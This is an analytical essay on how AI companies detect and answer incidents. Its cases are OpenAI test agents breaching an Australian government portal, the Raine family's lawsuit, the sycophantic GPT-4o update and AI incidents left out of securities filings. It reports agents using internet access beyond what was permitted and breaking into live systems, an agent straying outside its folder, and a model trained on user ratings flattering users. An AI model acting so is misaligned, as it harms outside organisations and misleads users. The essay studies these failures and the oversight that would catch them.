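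OpenAI was slow to notice because nothing alerted its staff at the time. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

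Searching old records is much harder. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's models are reading about 50 petabytes of material on around 7,000 dedicated chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The company has so far informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

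The delay after discovery had other causes. Kwon said that OpenAI wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. Checking first can prevent a false alarm, which would be embarrassing and waste the government's time, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, could have been examining its own logs in the meantime. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, so any weakness in the portal may have stayed open while OpenAI was checking. He now says it is better to inform people even with partial information.

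What OpenAI missed in June is easier to excuse than what it did in August. In June it had not yet seen its agents attack Hugging Face. But it could have known that a model with internet access might access someone else's website, and a list of permitted addresses is an old and simple precaution. By August it knew that its agents broke into live systems and knew about this breach in particular.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI. The Australian government is reviewing the breach, including whether it broke Australian law, and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory reporting. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the second delay.

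### The Raine family's complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, with 181 scoring above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. They also allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.

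OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It told the court in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. It is for the court to decide between these accounts.

If the family's figures are right, the missing step was triage of the whole account. A single message that scores 50% may well be a false flag, and an automatic reply with a helpline number is a reasonable response to it. Twenty-three messages above 90% from one teenager, with the weekly count rising, are much stronger evidence, but the pattern is visible only when the messages are counted together. OpenAI's own figure of a hundred suggestions to seek help shows that the software kept responding to signs of distress, but also that repeating the same response did not end them.

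To judge OpenAI fairly, a court or reviewer would need to know what its staff could have seen while Adam was alive. Scores that software produced during the conversations, and that staff could open, would weigh heavily against the company, whereas scores calculated afterwards from stored messages would show only what a better process might have caught. The court or reviewer would also need to know how many other accounts looked similar. If 10,000 accounts a week showed the same rising pattern, reading each for ten minutes would take about 42 full-time staff, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford.

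Users would also lose some privacy under such reviews. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The following month it introduced parental controls, under which trained staff review flagged signs of acute distress and may alert a parent. This review applies only to teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's.

### The GPT-4o update

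Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, people at the company had tried the model and some of them had doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened to those doubts. ("Sycophancy" here includes validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, as well as flattery.)

OpenAI used several kinds of check before a release:

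- scored tests of abilities such as maths and coding, and of personality
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, known as "vibe checks"
- safety evaluations, which could block a release but mostly concerned malicious users
- a trial with a small number of users, called an A/B test, which compared ratings, preferences and usage.

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the model did well on scored tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec explicitly discourages it, but none of the pre-release checks measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers, and it released the update.

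| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update to users |
| 25–27 April | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage |
| 28 April | Began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| 2 May | Published its explanation and promised changes |

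The good result in the trial was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had introduced a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial judged the model partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test that measures approval, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that the model had become too sycophantic. The only relevant evidence that did not depend on user ratings was the testers' unease, which was vague.

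The software developer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and user trial overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, is more sympathetic to OpenAI. It points out that odd models are common during development, that what is wrong with them can be very hard to describe, and that relying on an impression that a model is odd feels risky when hundreds of other signals look fine.

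Whether OpenAI should have stopped depends on how often testers felt the same unease about updates that turned out well, and OpenAI hasn't published that. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers are uneasy about 90% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. They would be uneasy about 36 of every 100 updates, and nine of those 36 would be faulty. A one in four chance of a serious fault is too low to justify cancelling an update, but high enough to justify a few more days of testing for a product that had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the withdrawal.

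So the decision looks poor even without hindsight, though for a narrower reason than the one Willison gives. OpenAI knew that its testers were uneasy, that sycophancy was a risk and that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It could have asked the testers for examples and written a quick test based on them.

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and announced six changes. It would:

1. treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative
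2. sometimes add an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback
3. give more weight to hands-on testing
4. improve its scored tests and user trials
5. test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
6. announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

It also said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. The first change matters most because, like a bar in Scriven's logic, it stops good averages from cancelling out a serious doubt. But someone still has to decide when a tester's unease is serious enough, and OpenAI doesn't say in the post who that is or when it would check that the changes had worked.

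### Incidents missing from securities filings

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about material risks and events, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined whether known AI incidents appear in company filings. Of 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

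| Strongest related disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The seven incidents in the top two rows came from four companies and mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for winding down a business that bought and sold homes using an algorithm. General Motors reported $478 million connected with restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 57 incidents in which a generative model made an error appeared in the top two rows. The general language was often only loosely related to what had happened, and it matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 of the 278 cases.

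*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) found a similar result in a larger sample. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). The two studies aren't independent, because both draw on the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* also compared each incident with the risks the company had warned about beforehand and in its next regular filing. In half the cases, the company had never mentioned that type of risk.

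Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies include a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it.

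Companies now warn investors about more kinds of AI risk than they did in 2022. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that the company's warnings never mentioned fell from 68% that year to 26% in the first half of 2026. But when an incident was of a type the company had already warned about, the company left the warning unchanged or made only unspecific revisions about 88% of the time. For example, an investor could read that chatbots may produce harmful output without learning that the company's own chatbot had already done so.

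#### What the samples can't show

Neither study found that a company broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident may be immaterial, and an error that would ruin a small firm may not matter to Alphabet's investors. The incidents were not secret, since the databases collect them largely from the press, but the filings lack the company's own acknowledgement of them.

The counts are also somewhat uncertain. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the "legal consequence" row, so the total of seven could be as low as five. The researchers read every relevant filing for 40 other incidents and found no disclosures that their searches had missed. Because they checked only 40, the true miss rate could still be about 7%, or roughly 20 of the remaining 300 incidents. Even at that rate, fewer than one incident in ten would have appeared in the filings.

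Both samples leave out private companies, which is the most important gap. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, according to Allmendinger and colleagues, but it files no such reports. Both samples also miss failures that never reached the press.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that companies include AI risks in their existing filings. They point to a 2023 rule that requires companies to report material cybersecurity events within four days. A similar rule for AI would set a deadline, but if it covered only material incidents, it would probably miss most of the 307. A rule that listed the events to report, whether or not they mattered to investors, would catch more. Some evidence suggests that such disclosure changes behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at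 American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

### How companies respond in public

Companies can also acknowledge an incident outside their filings. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for such responses among the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2025. Editors had tagged 163 news reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. (The paper gives this total as 64 in one place, but its other figures fit 163.) Only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Most of the rest were reactions from other people, such as victims and legislators, or quotations journalists had obtained from a company.

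In the official statements, the companies all said they intended to learn, but Richards and colleagues found that none explained what it was learning or would do differently. One statement came from Microsoft, after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, and another from a firm whose security robot had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. OpenAI's post on sycophancy, published after the researchers had downloaded their data, is much more informative.

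Incidents were less likely to have a tagged response when the same organisation had developed and deployed the system, even though it was clear who was responsible. They made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up about 9% of the database and 29% of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes, and the responses came from people demanding action. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and the state committed to drafting a new law.

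Richards and colleagues also suggest that organisations get better responses than individual users do. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay harmed users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when another incident harmed an organisation. These are only two incidents, years apart, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

These figures don't reliably measure how often the industry responds, because the database collects incidents unevenly. Tagging also began only in 2023 and clearly departed from its own definition. A company that apologised privately to a victim, or fixed a fault without announcing it, would appear not to have responded.

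### What a finished process needs

In all these cases, somebody could have assessed or acted on the evidence with modest effort, but usually no arrangement obliged a particular person to do so. Such an arrangement needs a named decision-maker, a deadline, written reasons, corrective action and a later check that the action worked.

| Case | Decision-maker | Deadline | Written reasons | Corrective action | Later check |
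|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Nobody clearly responsible for telling the government | None known | Kwon explained the delay at the October hearing | Real-time alarm and immediate notice | One later hack reported within 48 hours |
| Raine, as alleged | Nobody who acted on the flags | None known | None known | Parental alerts, after Adam's death | None known |
| GPT-4o update | "We", in OpenAI's account | None for resolving the testers' doubts | Published a week after the release | Withdrawal and six promised changes | None scheduled in OpenAI's post |
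| Securities filings | The company | Set by the filing calendar | Not required for leaving an incident out | Outside the filing rules | Outside the filing rules |

The entries describe what is public, and OpenAI may have internal records that would fill some of the gaps. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies preserve organisational records, including who approved a change, what risks they assumed and how staff could escalate a warning. Such records also protect decision-makers against outcome bias. Notes dated before the outcome show what they had read, what else needed attention that week and why they chose as they did, so reviewers can see whether they had good reasons that turned out to be wrong.

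In the deletion case, the company could make the head of IT responsible for any flag about lost data and give her two working days to decide on each one. She would write a paragraph saying that the agent had followed a shortcut out of its folder and that this broke the rule. The correction might be a setting that stops the agent from following shortcuts. A month later, someone outside her team would give the agent the same task on a copy of the drive, with a shortcut in the folder.

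The number of runs they need depends on how often the fault used to occur. If the agent strayed in 30% of runs before the change, ten clean runs would be fairly convincing, because an unchanged agent would produce them only about 3% of the time. If it strayed in 1% of runs, an unchanged agent would probably produce ten clean runs anyway, so the tester would need about 300. OpenAI's 48-hour notice to New South Wales is encouraging, but only as much as a single clean run would be. It shows that the new alarm and the new rule worked together once, on a breach the alarm detected. To find out how many breaches the alarm misses, OpenAI could replay the June session and others like it, and have someone outside the team that built the alarm count how many set it off.
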